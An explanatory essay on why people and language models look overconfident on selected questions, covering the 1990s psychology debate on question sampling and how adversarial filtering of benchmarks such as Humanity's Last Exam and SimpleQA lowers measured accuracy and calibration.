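The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues described the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Several included a misleading cue that larger models followed more often.

One task, Hindsight Neglect, described a bet and its outcome and asked whether taking the bet had been the right decision. The right answer depended on the odds, but in the worked examples good bets always won and bad bets always lost. The test questions reversed this, so a model that judged each decision by its outcome was wrong every time. Another task, NeQA, added "not" to two-choice questions. Small models scored about 50%, while larger ones scored lower because they tended to answer as if the "not" were missing.

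Later models reversed much of this trend. Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on larger models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), and accuracy still fell with size on only four. On six others, accuracy fell at first and then rose in the largest models. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got every Hindsight Neglect question right.

The contest showed that a model can learn enough to follow a misleading cue before it learns enough to resist it. But entrants had looked for tasks that large models failed, and the main results compared models of different sizes rather than answers with different confidence levels. The results are evidence that models can score below chance on two-choice questions, but not that their accuracy dips at 50% confidence.

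## Is overconfidence produced by the way questions are sampled?

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize searched for tasks that large models fail. People who write general-knowledge quizzes may unintentionally do something similar, because a question with a surprising answer is more fun than one everybody gets right. If so, cues that work in daily life will fail more often on the quiz, and people will look overconfident even if their confidence would be about right on ordinary questions. Psychologists argued over this idea throughout the 1990s, and their data suggest that the choice of questions causes a large part, but not all, of the overconfidence on two-choice quizzes.

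### Random city pairs against a general-knowledge quiz

Gigerenzer and colleagues found no earlier study of confidence in knowledge that had defined a population of questions and sampled it at random. They did so with the 65 West German cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants. For their first experiment, they drew 25 of these cities at random and used all 300 possible pairs, which makes the pairs a representative sample. The 50 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle lived earlier, came from an earlier study and were a selected sample, meaning someone had picked them.

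A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and 210 pairs from a new sample of 21 cities. This time the instructions stressed that, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right.

| Experiment and questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| First, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
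| Second, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |
| Second, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |

In the first experiment, accuracy was 19 points lower on the general-knowledge questions than on the city pairs, but confidence was only 4 points lower. In the second experiment, students were slightly overconfident even on the random pairs. Of the 97 students, 60 were overconfident on them and 37 were underconfident. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 40. On the general-knowledge questions, 92 of the 97 were overconfident.

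The first experiment also tested two popular remedies for overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, and offered half of them 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in their group. The warning made no measurable difference. The prize raised overconfidence by 3.6 points on average and left accuracy unchanged. Switching from selected to random questions removed all the overconfidence.

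Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala, had independently developed a similar theory. In his early work, he used random samples of questions from several domains and found almost no overconfidence overall. In *The Overconfidence Phenomenon as a Consequence of Informal Experimenter-Guided Selection of Almanac Items* (1994), he blamed overconfidence on the casual way researchers pick their questions.

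### Accuracy at 50% confidence on each set

The Konstanz students' accuracy at 50% confidence was 56.3% overall, but about six in seven of their answers were about cities. Their accuracy on the general-knowledge questions could therefore have been far lower without changing the overall figure much. The other printed figures allow a rough estimate of it.

When the students were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time on the city pairs, 72.4% on the general-knowledge questions and 88.8% on both together. These percentages imply that about 560 of the 5,166 answers given at 100% confidence were to general-knowledge questions, or 14% of the roughly 4,000 general-knowledge answers. The other general-knowledge answers were right 49.7% of the time.

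The remaining answers still include those with confidence between 81% and 99%, which were more accurate than that. Accuracy was 66.3% in the 91–99% category and 58.0% in the 81–90% category. If these two categories made up the same share of the general-knowledge answers as of all answers, the answers with 50% to 80% confidence were right about 47% of the time.

The students very probably scored below half on the selected questions when their confidence was low or moderate. The calculation can't isolate the 50% category, but accuracy usually rises with confidence, so accuracy at 50% confidence was probably no higher than 47%. On the random city pairs, it must then have been above 56.3%. Whether the same students, using the same scale, scored above or below half apparently depended on how the questions were chosen.

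But the shortfall is small, and the set had only 50 questions. If the students did no better than chance on most of the questions they were unsure about, three questions that all of them missed would produce the shortfall.

### A matched set of city questions

The two sets also differed in topic, so the students might have been well calibrated about cities and overconfident about everything else. To check this, Gigerenzer and colleagues counted how many students had answered each general-knowledge question correctly, then picked 50 of the 300 city pairs to match the questions in difficulty. The calibration curve for these pairs showed about the same overconfidence as the curve for general knowledge, so the topic was not the cause.

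The researchers used the students' own answers to pick the pairs, so accuracy in the matched set was bound to be low. The only open question was whether confidence would also fall.

Confidence hardly fell. This could be because the pairs that students miss are mostly ones where an otherwise good cue misleads them, or because people can't tell hard questions from easy ones. The matched set rules out the topic as an explanation, but it can't distinguish between these two. Luck is a lesser problem, because with 80 answers to each question, chance typically moves a question's accuracy by five or six points.

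### Estimates of the total score

People can be overconfident about their individual answers without overestimating their total score. After every 50 questions, the students in the first experiment estimated how many they had answered correctly.

| Out of 50 questions | Implied by confidence | Students' estimate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 33 | 25 | 26 |
| Random city pairs | 35 | 27 | 36 |

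On the general-knowledge questions, the estimates were almost exactly right, but confidence in the single answers was much too high. On the city pairs, that confidence was accurate, but the estimates were nine answers too low.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this with the example of a wine taster whose friend sometimes serves an untypical bottle. The taster can be fairly sure where each wine comes from, because flavour is usually a good guide, but still expect to make more mistakes overall than that confidence implies, knowing the friend's habits. Similarly, they argue, students judge a single answer by what is generally true of cities, but judge their total score by how tests usually go. Students expect tests to contain some trick questions, so they underestimate their score on a test that has no more of them than ordinary life does.

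The students' good estimates on the general-knowledge questions are not very impressive, because someone who always guessed "about half" would have done as well. Their estimates for the two sets differed by only about one answer in 50, although their real scores differed by nine or ten. In the second experiment, the estimates were 52.0% for general knowledge and 63.5% for the city pairs, so they did follow accuracy to some extent.

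That experiment also varied how many questions the students answered before each estimate. With 50 questions, average confidence was 18.9 points above the estimated score on general knowledge and 15.7 points above it on city pairs. With two questions, the gaps were 6.9 and 3.3 points, probably because the students could still remember how sure they had been.

Many students were aware of the difference. When asked what percentage of their answers at 100% confidence were right, 67 of the 97 gave a figure below 100%. Most explained that they had been certain each time, but knew some answers would be wrong and couldn't tell which. Moore and Healy (2008) object that researchers routinely assume different types of overconfidence have the same psychological causes. The students' results illustrate the risk of that assumption, since the same people on the same questions overrated their single answers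 but not their score.

### The reply that random questions are easier

Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), pointed out that the random city pairs were much easier than the general-knowledge questions. The hard-easy effect could therefore explain the whole result, and how the researchers chose the questions might not matter.

One study tested whether sampling questions at random removes overconfidence. People saw random pairs of American states and judged which state had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. Their accuracy was 68% on population, 51% on voting and 49% on education. Their average confidence was higher than their accuracy, so random sampling had not removed the overconfidence.

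Griffin and Tversky explained overconfidence differently. In their account, which Tversky (1990) summarised in an early report, *Decision Under Conflict*, people respond mainly to how strong the evidence looks and too little to how reliable it is. For instance, a warm letter of recommendation impresses them even if the writer isn't very credible. As a result, they are overconfident when evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when it is modest but reliable.

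In one study that Tversky describes, people played a series of games in which each player chose whether to cooperate, and predicted their own choices and those of a partner they had met briefly. They were overconfident about the partner and slightly underconfident about themselves. Trick questions can't easily explain this result, since nobody had picked the partner's choices for being surprising.

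The voting and education results are harder to interpret. Accuracy on both was about 50%, the bottom of the confidence scale, so people's average confidence could only match or exceed their accuracy. Juslin and colleagues objected that one could also "prove" that people are underconfident by giving them questions that almost everyone gets right. The objection is fair for small gaps between confidence and accuracy, but people who score no better than chance and still report more than 50% confidence are trusting cues that don't work, whatever the scale's range.

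Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory allows for overconfidence on randomly sampled questions. They named two possible causes of overconfidence, a selected set of questions and cues that people wrongly believe to be valid, and they predicted zero overconfidence only in domains people know well. Students who grew up in West Germany had plenty of experience with the sizes of German cities, while few Americans can have had much practice comparing voting rates between states. This defence is weak unless researchers decide in advance which domains are familiar, because otherwise they can attribute the overconfidence in any random sample to unfamiliarity.

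Other researchers soon reported more overconfidence on hard questions. They included Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, and Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*. Budescu, Wallsten and Au also modeled the random error in people's reports so that they could correct for it.

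### Hard questions without overconfidence

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation either, because some hard tasks produce less overconfidence than easier ones. In the 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the winners of upcoming basketball games. All three groups of participants were right less often about the games but more overconfident about general knowledge. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to how the questions were selected, since nobody can choose future games for their surprising results.

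In a 1988 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, people identified letters shown on a screen for a shorter or longer time. They got 63.5% right with the shorter exposure and 77.2% with the longer one, and were not significantly overconfident in either case.

An experimenter may also include misleading questions by accident. Robyn Dawes expected people to be well calibrated on tasks of perception. In 1980, he reported an experiment in which people judged which of two tones was longer. Their confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the second tone was longer, but they were very overconfident when the first was longer. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a known illusion that makes the more recent of two tones seem longer, which made every trial with a longer first tone a misleading question.

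### The review of 130 samples

By the late 1990s, there were enough studies to compare the effects of selection and difficulty. Juslin and colleagues collected every data set they had in June 1998 in which people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence on a 50–100% scale. They counted a sample of questions as representative only if researchers had drawn it at random from a defined population, and counted all others as selected.

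| | Selected samples | Representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 95 | 35 |
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
| Average gap in either direction (points) | 10 | 3 |

Average confidence was the same on both kinds of sample, and only accuracy differed. This fits the idea that people trust the same cues equally on all questions, and that the cues fail more often on selected ones. The last row shows that the result for random samples isn't due to large opposite errors cancelling out.

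To address Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues compared selected samples with representative (randomly drawn) samples of equal difficulty. They took the 12 representative samples with accuracy below 70% and matched each with all the selected samples that had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point, which gave 29 selected samples. Accuracy was 65% in both groups, but overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the representative ones, each with a margin of error of 2 points.

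If only difficulty mattered, the two figures should have been about equal, so selection seems to add some overconfidence of its own. But the hard random samples were still overconfident by 5 points, more than the margin of error, so half of the overconfidence on hard quizzes remained without selection.

Some of those 5 points could come from an unlucky draw of questions, because a researcher who looks only at random samples with low accuracy is selecting the unlucky draws. Response error at the ends of the scale also contributes.

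The comparison has other limits. It covers samples with an accuracy of about 65%, not ones near 50% like Griffin and Tversky's questions about voting and education. The samples came from separate studies that differed in many ways besides how the questions were chosen. Juslin and colleagues were also defending their own theory, and 17 of the 35 representative samples came from their laboratory. They checked whether Swedish participants explained the result, and found that the difference between selected and random questions was larger in the Swedish data but also significant in the other data.

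In the review, a line fitted to all the representative samples gives an expected overconfidence of about 12 points on very hard questions, where accuracy is 50%, compared with 20 points for selected samples. Griffin and Tversky's finding of overconfidence on hard random questions is therefore in line with the other random samples. The two sides disagreed about whether this overconfidence reveals a bias in people's thinking. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own data for scale ends and measurement error, the expected overconfidence at 50% accuracy fell to about 3 points.

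### Two random samples, two results

Hoffrage, who co-developed the 1991 theory, ran two further tests around that time but did not publish them in a journal until 2011. In one, 100 students in Salzburg compared famous people drawn from a list of 286 names. They judged who had lived longer, which is hard, and who was born earlier, which is easier for pairs such as Plato and Einstein.

| Question | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
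|---|---|---|---|
| Who lived to be older? | 62.3% | 57.1% | 5.2 |
| Who was born earlier? | 76.8% | 73.5% | 3.3 |

Accuracy differed by 16 points between the two questions, but overconfidence differed by only 2. In Konstanz, a 19-point difference in accuracy had come with a 15-point difference in overconfidence. It is hard to see how difficulty alone could explain both results. The students lowered their confidence on the hard question about famous people by almost as much as their accuracy fell, which people had not done on the selected quiz.

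Hoffrage's other test went against the theory. Students in Salzburg compared American cities from either the 75 largest or the 32 largest. For two groups, the computer drew the pairs purely at random. The group with the 75 largest cities was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 70.7% and an accuracy of 72.3%. The group with the 32 largest had an average confidence of 73.6% but an accuracy of 61.5%. This overconfidence of 12 points is almost as large as what the Konstanz students showed on general knowledge, although nobody had selected these pairs to be misleading.

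Each of these groups had only ten students, but the same pattern appeared in four other groups, for which Hoffrage controlled how many cities in each pair the students had heard of. Overconfidence was 9 to 10 points with the smaller set of cities and close to zero with the larger one.

The students knew more about the biggest cities and felt surer when comparing them. But big cities are closer to each other in size, and having heard of a city is a weaker clue to its size when most people have heard of nearly all the others. In pairs where a student had merely heard of one city and had never heard of the other, the recognised city was larger 70.1% of the time among the 75 largest cities and 60.6% of the time among the 32 largest. The students' own estimates rose from 61.4% to 63.8%.

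Hoffrage concedes that this result challenges the theory. It also makes the idea of a "representative" sample less solid than it seemed, because random samples from the two lists of cities can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of people. The theory doesn't specify which list people have in mind when they judge their confidence, and Hoffrage admits to having no good answer.

### Where opinion stands

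No one seems to have settled the dispute since, but the positions have moved closer together. In *Overconfidence?*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions after separating real effects from statistical ones. It varied by topic, but not with the topic's difficulty. They found much more overconfidence when people gave a range meant to contain the right number, such as a city's population. Juslin and colleagues agree that people's ranges are too narrow, and accept that a sampling theory needn't assume people are perfectly adapted to their surroundings.

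Harvey concluded in 1997 that no single theory could account for everything that affects people's confidence. That still seems right for two-choice questions. Question selection lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, but some overconfidence remains, and it varies with the topic and the population researchers sample from.

### Selection and the 50% bin

With response error of the size found in Uppsala, accuracy in the 50% bin of a random sample would be about 57%. In the review, accuracy was 8 points lower on selected samples than on random ones with the same average confidence. If selection lowers accuracy equally at every level of confidence, accuracy in the 50% bin of a typical quiz would be about 49%.

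Ordinary question selection may therefore be just enough to cancel the advantage people normally have at the low end of the confidence scale. Stronger selection would push them clearly below chance. The 50 general-knowledge questions in Konstanz seem to have pushed people slightly below chance, and Koriat's deliberately deceptive questions probably pushed them far below it.

Random sampling makes below-chance accuracy much less likely. Luck aside, accuracy in the 50% bin of a random sample can fall below one half only if the cues people rely on when unsure are wrong more often than right in that domain. On Griffin and Tversky's questions about voting and education, people seem to have relied on cues with almost no validity, and they still scored 51% and 49%. To do much worse, they would have needed misleading cues. For example, someone might judge how many adults in a state finished high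 school by how many famous universities it has. If states with famous universities tended to have fewer high-school graduates, that person would score below chance even on a random sample of states.

A cue can also be valid in general but wrong in the cases where people hesitate. Hoffrage's data contain 1,308 pairs in which a student had merely heard of one city and had never heard of the other. In 263 of these, the student picked the unknown city. Average confidence in those answers was 54.9%, but only 39.2% were right. Someone guessing would almost never score that low on so many questions. Yet the pairs were random within each type rather than chosen to mislead.

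These 263 answers, which look like a dip, are all the answers that went against recognition, rather than a confidence bin. When the student recognised only one city in a pair, that city was larger 64.4% of the time. A student who tossed a coin on every such pair would be right half the time overall, but only 36% of the time when the coin picked the unknown city. A real bin near 50% would also contain other answers, such as those for the 579 pairs in which the student had heard of neither city. Those answers were 56.5% right at an average confidence of 55.9%, and adding them to the 263 raises accuracy to 51%.

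Accuracy in the 50% bin can dip below chance only if answers that go against a valid cue collect there while answers that follow the cue get higher confidence. The students showed this pattern to some extent, since their confidence averaged 65.0% when they picked the recognised city. If a student chose between the cities in each of these pairs by tossing a coin, and reported 65% confidence for the recognised city and 50% for the other, the answers at 65% would be almost perfectly calibrated and those at 50% would be right only 36% of the time.

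## What happens when questions are kept because models fail them?

When a test is made of questions that a model got wrong, accuracy in a perfectly calibrated 50% bin can fall far below one half. Quiz writers may favour surprising questions without meaning to, but people who build tests for language models often select for failure on purpose. They put each candidate question to one or more models and keep it only if the models get it wrong, a method researchers call adversarial filtering.

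### How a filter changes a bin

Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 two-choice questions at 50% confidence and gets 500 right. A filter then keeps every question the model got wrong and half of those it got right. That leaves 500 wrong answers and 250 right ones, so accuracy on the remaining questions is 33%, although neither the model nor its confidence has changed.

In general, let p be the accuracy in a bin before filtering and k the share of right answers that survive. Right answers then make up kp of the original bin and wrong answers 1 − p, so

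accuracy after filtering = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If the filter also drops some wrong answers, the formula still works, but k is now the fraction of right answers kept divided by the fraction of wrong answers kept. The table applies the formula to a perfectly calibrated model.

| Confidence, and accuracy before filtering | k = 0.7 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 33% | 17% |
| 60% | 51% | 43% | 23% |
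| 70% | 62% | 54% | 32% |
| 80% | 74% | 67% | 44% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 64% |

Even a mild filter is enough to push the bottom bin below chance. Removing three in ten of the questions the model gets right lowers that bin's accuracy from 50% to 41%. Accuracy falls in the higher bins too. With k = 0.5, the 70% bin loses 16 points, about as much as the 50% bin. The model looks overconfident at every level in the table, and the 50% bin falls below chance most easily because it starts at chance.

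### Selection by confidence

Researchers can also choose questions by how confident the model is, without looking at whether it is right. This can lower the overall score, but it doesn't change the accuracy within each confidence bin. Suppose a calibrated model gives 900 answers at 95% confidence and 100 at 55%, and gets 910 of the 1,000 right, or 91%. If a researcher draws 100 answers at random from each group, about 150 of the 200 will be right, or 75%, but accuracy within the two groups will still be about 95% and 55%.

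Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, sampled questions by model confidence to study how much people trust a model's explanations. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answer 14,042 four-choice questions, then drew 350 for each model, spread roughly evenly over confidence levels from 20% to 100%. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its subset and PaLM2 on 50%. These scores don't show how accurate the models were on the full set. A calibration curve drawn from the subset is still sound, because within each confidence level, a question's chance of being picked didn't depend on whether the model answered it correctly.

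### Asking the same model again

If researchers keep only the questions a model answered wrong and then score those same answers, its accuracy is zero by construction. Usually, though, the model answers the remaining questions again, and its accuracy depends on how consistently it gets them wrong.

Let q be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly on any one attempt. The question survives one failed attempt with probability 1 − q, and the model then gets it right on the next attempt with probability q. Averaging over all the questions in the bin, written E, gives

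accuracy on retest = E[q(1 − q)] / E[1 − q]

If every question is a true coin flip, q is always 0.5 and the formula gives 50%. The model failed the kept questions through unlucky guesses, and it should get about half of them right next time. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives 33%. If the model always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, the formula gives zero.

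Stricter filters ask for several failures. The table compares different rules on two-choice questions, for a bin with 50% accuracy before filtering.

| Rule for keeping a question | True coin flips | q spread evenly | Always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least one failure in four attempts | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| One attempt, failed | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Two attempts, both failed | 50% | 25% | 0% |
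| Four attempts, all failed | 50% | 17% | 0% |

The retest formula for a single failed attempt can also be written as μ − σ²/(1 − μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of q. If the model first answered half the questions in a bin correctly, a retest accuracy of 41% implies that q has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across questions.

A dip on retest that is too large to be luck shows that the model keeps leaning towards the wrong answer on some questions. It doesn't show that the model's confidence was wrong before the filter. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions in a bin and a 10% chance on the rest. It is right half the time overall, and if it can't tell the two kinds apart, 50% is the correct confidence. If we kept only the questions it failed once, it would score 18% on average on a retest.

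The model's score on a retest also depends on how the researcher gets an answer from the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the wrong option 51% and the right one 49%. If it samples its answer from those probabilities, each attempt is nearly a coin flip, so the filter barely lowers its score on a retest. If the researcher always takes the more probable option, the same prompt will produce the same wrong answer, and the model will score zero on such questions.

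### Why a different model loses less

A filter built with one model hurts another only to the extent that the two fail the same questions. For two equally accurate models, let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models fail exactly the same questions. On the questions the filtering model got wrong,

accuracy of the other model = p(1 − ρ)

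The retest is a special case where ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same model. When q is spread evenly, ρ is one third, which gives the 33% in the table.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured these correlations for 15 current models from nine providers. The average was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, MMLU-Pro. Models from the same provider made slightly more similar errors than models from different ones (0.53 against 0.46 on the mix, 0.40 against 0.38 on MMLU-Pro). By the formula, correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 would lower accuracy in a 50% bin to between 27% and 31%.

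That is probably too pessimistic. Chen's correlations cover whole tests, and two models can have correlated errors simply because some questions are easy for everyone and others hard. Questions in the same confidence bin vary less in difficulty, so the correlation there should be lower and the other model's accuracy closer to 50%.

A filter that requires every model in a large group to fail keeps few questions. In Chen's data, all 15 models failed only about 3% of the questions in either set. In a larger group, all 67 models failed 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as Chen's statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. So models seem to fail some questions for a common reason, and a strict filter keeps those questions.

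Models may fail the same question because one wrong answer attracts many of them. Two models that both fail a two-choice question must agree, since there is only one wrong option, so tests with more options give better evidence of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas models picking at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question on its test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions,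 so a filter requiring all of them to fail would keep only 1.6%.

Models' errors also become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found this even for models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a measure that allows for agreement by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, an overlap of 82%. An observed overlap of 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%, so it scores 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and which wrong answer each one prefers. If the trend continues, a filter built with one company's best model will select questions that competitors' models also get wrong, more often than such filters used to.

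### Do filtered tests single out the filtering model?

Early tests were filtered to remove giveaways. *SWAG* (2018) asked which of several endings best continued a description of a scene. It replaced wrong endings that simple classifiers could spot from their style, until the classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to close to chance. *HellaSwag* (2019) filtered its endings with a stronger model, BERT, and lowered BERT's accuracy to below 30%, compared with 25% for guessing among four endings.

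Later builders filtered whole questions. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote questions in three rounds to fool a model, and the researchers trained a new model after each round. The task was to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so chance is 33%. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of popular falsehoods, combines 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 with 380 unfiltered ones. It also reports results for each group, so readers can check whether a result holds without the filter.

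In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether such filtering makes questions harder for the model used as the filter than for other models. They took four existing data sets and filtered each with 18 models. Their program trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated this on the rest. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

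Filtering with stronger models generally made the question sets harder for all models. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, with chance at 33%. But the effect was largest on the model used for filtering. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on the set it had filtered, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues also tested models on *Adversarial NLI*, where filtering clearly pushed one model below chance. People wrote the questions for the second and third rounds to fool RoBERTa-Large. On those rounds, RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, while most models scored about at chance and the largest DeBERTa models scored above it.

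The question writers faced a copy of the model that had also learned from *Adversarial NLI* questions, while Phang and colleagues trained their own copy only on older data. The stable errors therefore probably came from the pretraining that the copies shared. The study covers only two models that question writers tried to fool, and it doesn't report how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

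The weakest models scored slightly higher on three of the four data sets when a stronger model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that weak models rely on crude cues. Filtering with a weak model then keeps the questions on which those cues lead to wrong answers, and other weak models do worse than chance on them. A stronger model gets some of these questions right, so filtering with it removes them.

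### Faulty answer keys survive the filter

When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose 30 of 1,000 two-choice questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and a model gives the right answer to 90% of both the sound and the faulty questions. It is marked wrong on 97 of the 970 sound questions and 27 of the 30 faulty ones. If only these 124 questions are kept, the share with a faulty key rises from 3% to 22%.

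Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more of the questions on which people disagreed. They saw this in two of their data sets, where five people had labelled each question. The disputed questions may be faulty, ambiguous or just difficult.

Mistakes in automatic grading can have the same effect. Chen first used a grading program that looked for the first letter in a reply, and its accuracy figure for Llama-4-Maverick, which gives long replies, was off by 26 percentage points. A filter based on those grades would have kept or dropped many questions because of grading errors.

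Faulty answer keys are a poor explanation for the below-chance scores, though. When a model's true accuracy is 50%, the grader marks half its answers wrong whether or not the key is right, so a filter that selects questions models fail keeps those with correct and faulty keys at the same rate. The questions with faulty keys are concentrated at high confidence, where they look like confident errors.

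### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on several popular tests. In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. They tested each submitted question on four models, or on six if it had no image. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers chose from the roughly 13,000 questions that passed.

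About a quarter of the test is multiple choice, with five or more options per question, so the test can't show the dip. But the same arithmetic applies. If six models guessed independently among five options, about 66% of the questions would be kept, and each model would have been right on 10% of those instead of its usual 20%. On a fresh attempt, it would score 20% again. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that models may do "worse than random chance" on these questions.

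The calibration error here is the root mean square of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight.

| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82% |
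| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | no | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text only) | no | 13.4% | 80% |

Grok 2 played no part in filtering the questions but still scored about as low as GPT-4o. Either the models share most of these errors or the questions were too hard for all of them. For written answers, the retest formula can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that knows nothing has a q near zero, not near one half.

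The filter alone could have produced a large part of the calibration errors, which Phan and colleagues take as a sign that models fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that is 81% confident in each of 70,000 attempts will get about 13,000 wrong. If the filter keeps exactly those, the model will get every question on the resulting test wrong while being 81% confident in each answer.

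A calibrated model could hardly do worse than that, because it would need about 130,000 attempts to produce 13,000 failures at 90% confidence. All four filtering models in the table have calibration errors above 81%, so some of their overconfidence is probably real, but it is hard to say how much. The 81% is an upper limit, reached only if the other filtering models never rejected a question that this one failed, so the filter probably contributed less. However, the calculation assumes that the reviewers' choices were unrelated to the models' confidence. The grading prompt also recorded 100% confidence whenever a reply gave none, which would inflate the error.

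Later models still did badly on the exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that in September 2025 all published scores were below 30% and most calibration errors were above 70%. These models' answers weren't used to filter the questions, so such filtering can't explain their confident errors, though they may share errors with the models that were used. Much stronger models have appeared since.

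The same paper points out that a model which is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. On a test where nearly every answer is wrong, a model could therefore score well on calibration by stating 5% confidence in every answer, even if it can't tell which questions it can answer.

### SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used a milder filter for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The question writers saw four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question if at least one reply was wrong. Suppose the same rule were applied to two-choice questions, with all four replies coming from the model under test. If that model's chance of answering correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions it rates at 50%, its accuracy on them would fall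 from 50% to about 42%.

SimpleQA questions need free-form answers, such as the date an album went gold. A blind guess would almost never be right, so a model that gets fewer than half of its 50%-confidence answers right is not scoring below chance.

Wei and colleagues also tested Claude to see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, which suggests that the test is hard in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Of the questions each attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 38%. The filter may have lowered GPT-4o's score a little, or Claude may have skipped the questions it would have failed.

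Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They asked the models to state their confidence, which was consistently too high. They also asked each question 100 times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as a measure of confidence. By this second measure, o1-preview was roughly calibrated. The filter probably removed some questions that o1-preview would have got right, so on unfiltered questions the accuracy of its most common answers may exceed their frequency.

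In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-choice test, which has a nominal chance level of 25%. But one wrong option in each question is unrelated to the topic. A question about who won an engineering award, for example, included the option "Golden Gate". A model that rules out only that option and guesses among the other three is right a third of the time.

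They also ran GPT-4o 20 times on each of 1,000 questions, shuffling the options each time, and recorded how often it was right. They used this accuracy to measure difficulty, but it also estimates q. The same runs could show what a filter would do if one took every pair of runs on the same question in which one answer was wrong and counted how often the other was right. On two-choice questions, this would directly test whether answers at 50% confidence are coin flips or stable errors.

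### What filtered tests are good for

Except where the answer key is wrong, the questions in a filtered test expose real errors. Someone who asks a model one of them gets a wrong answer, often with high confidence, and that matters however the question was found. Filtering also leaves room to measure progress. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. A hard test can therefore need far fewer questions than an easy one to measure progress.

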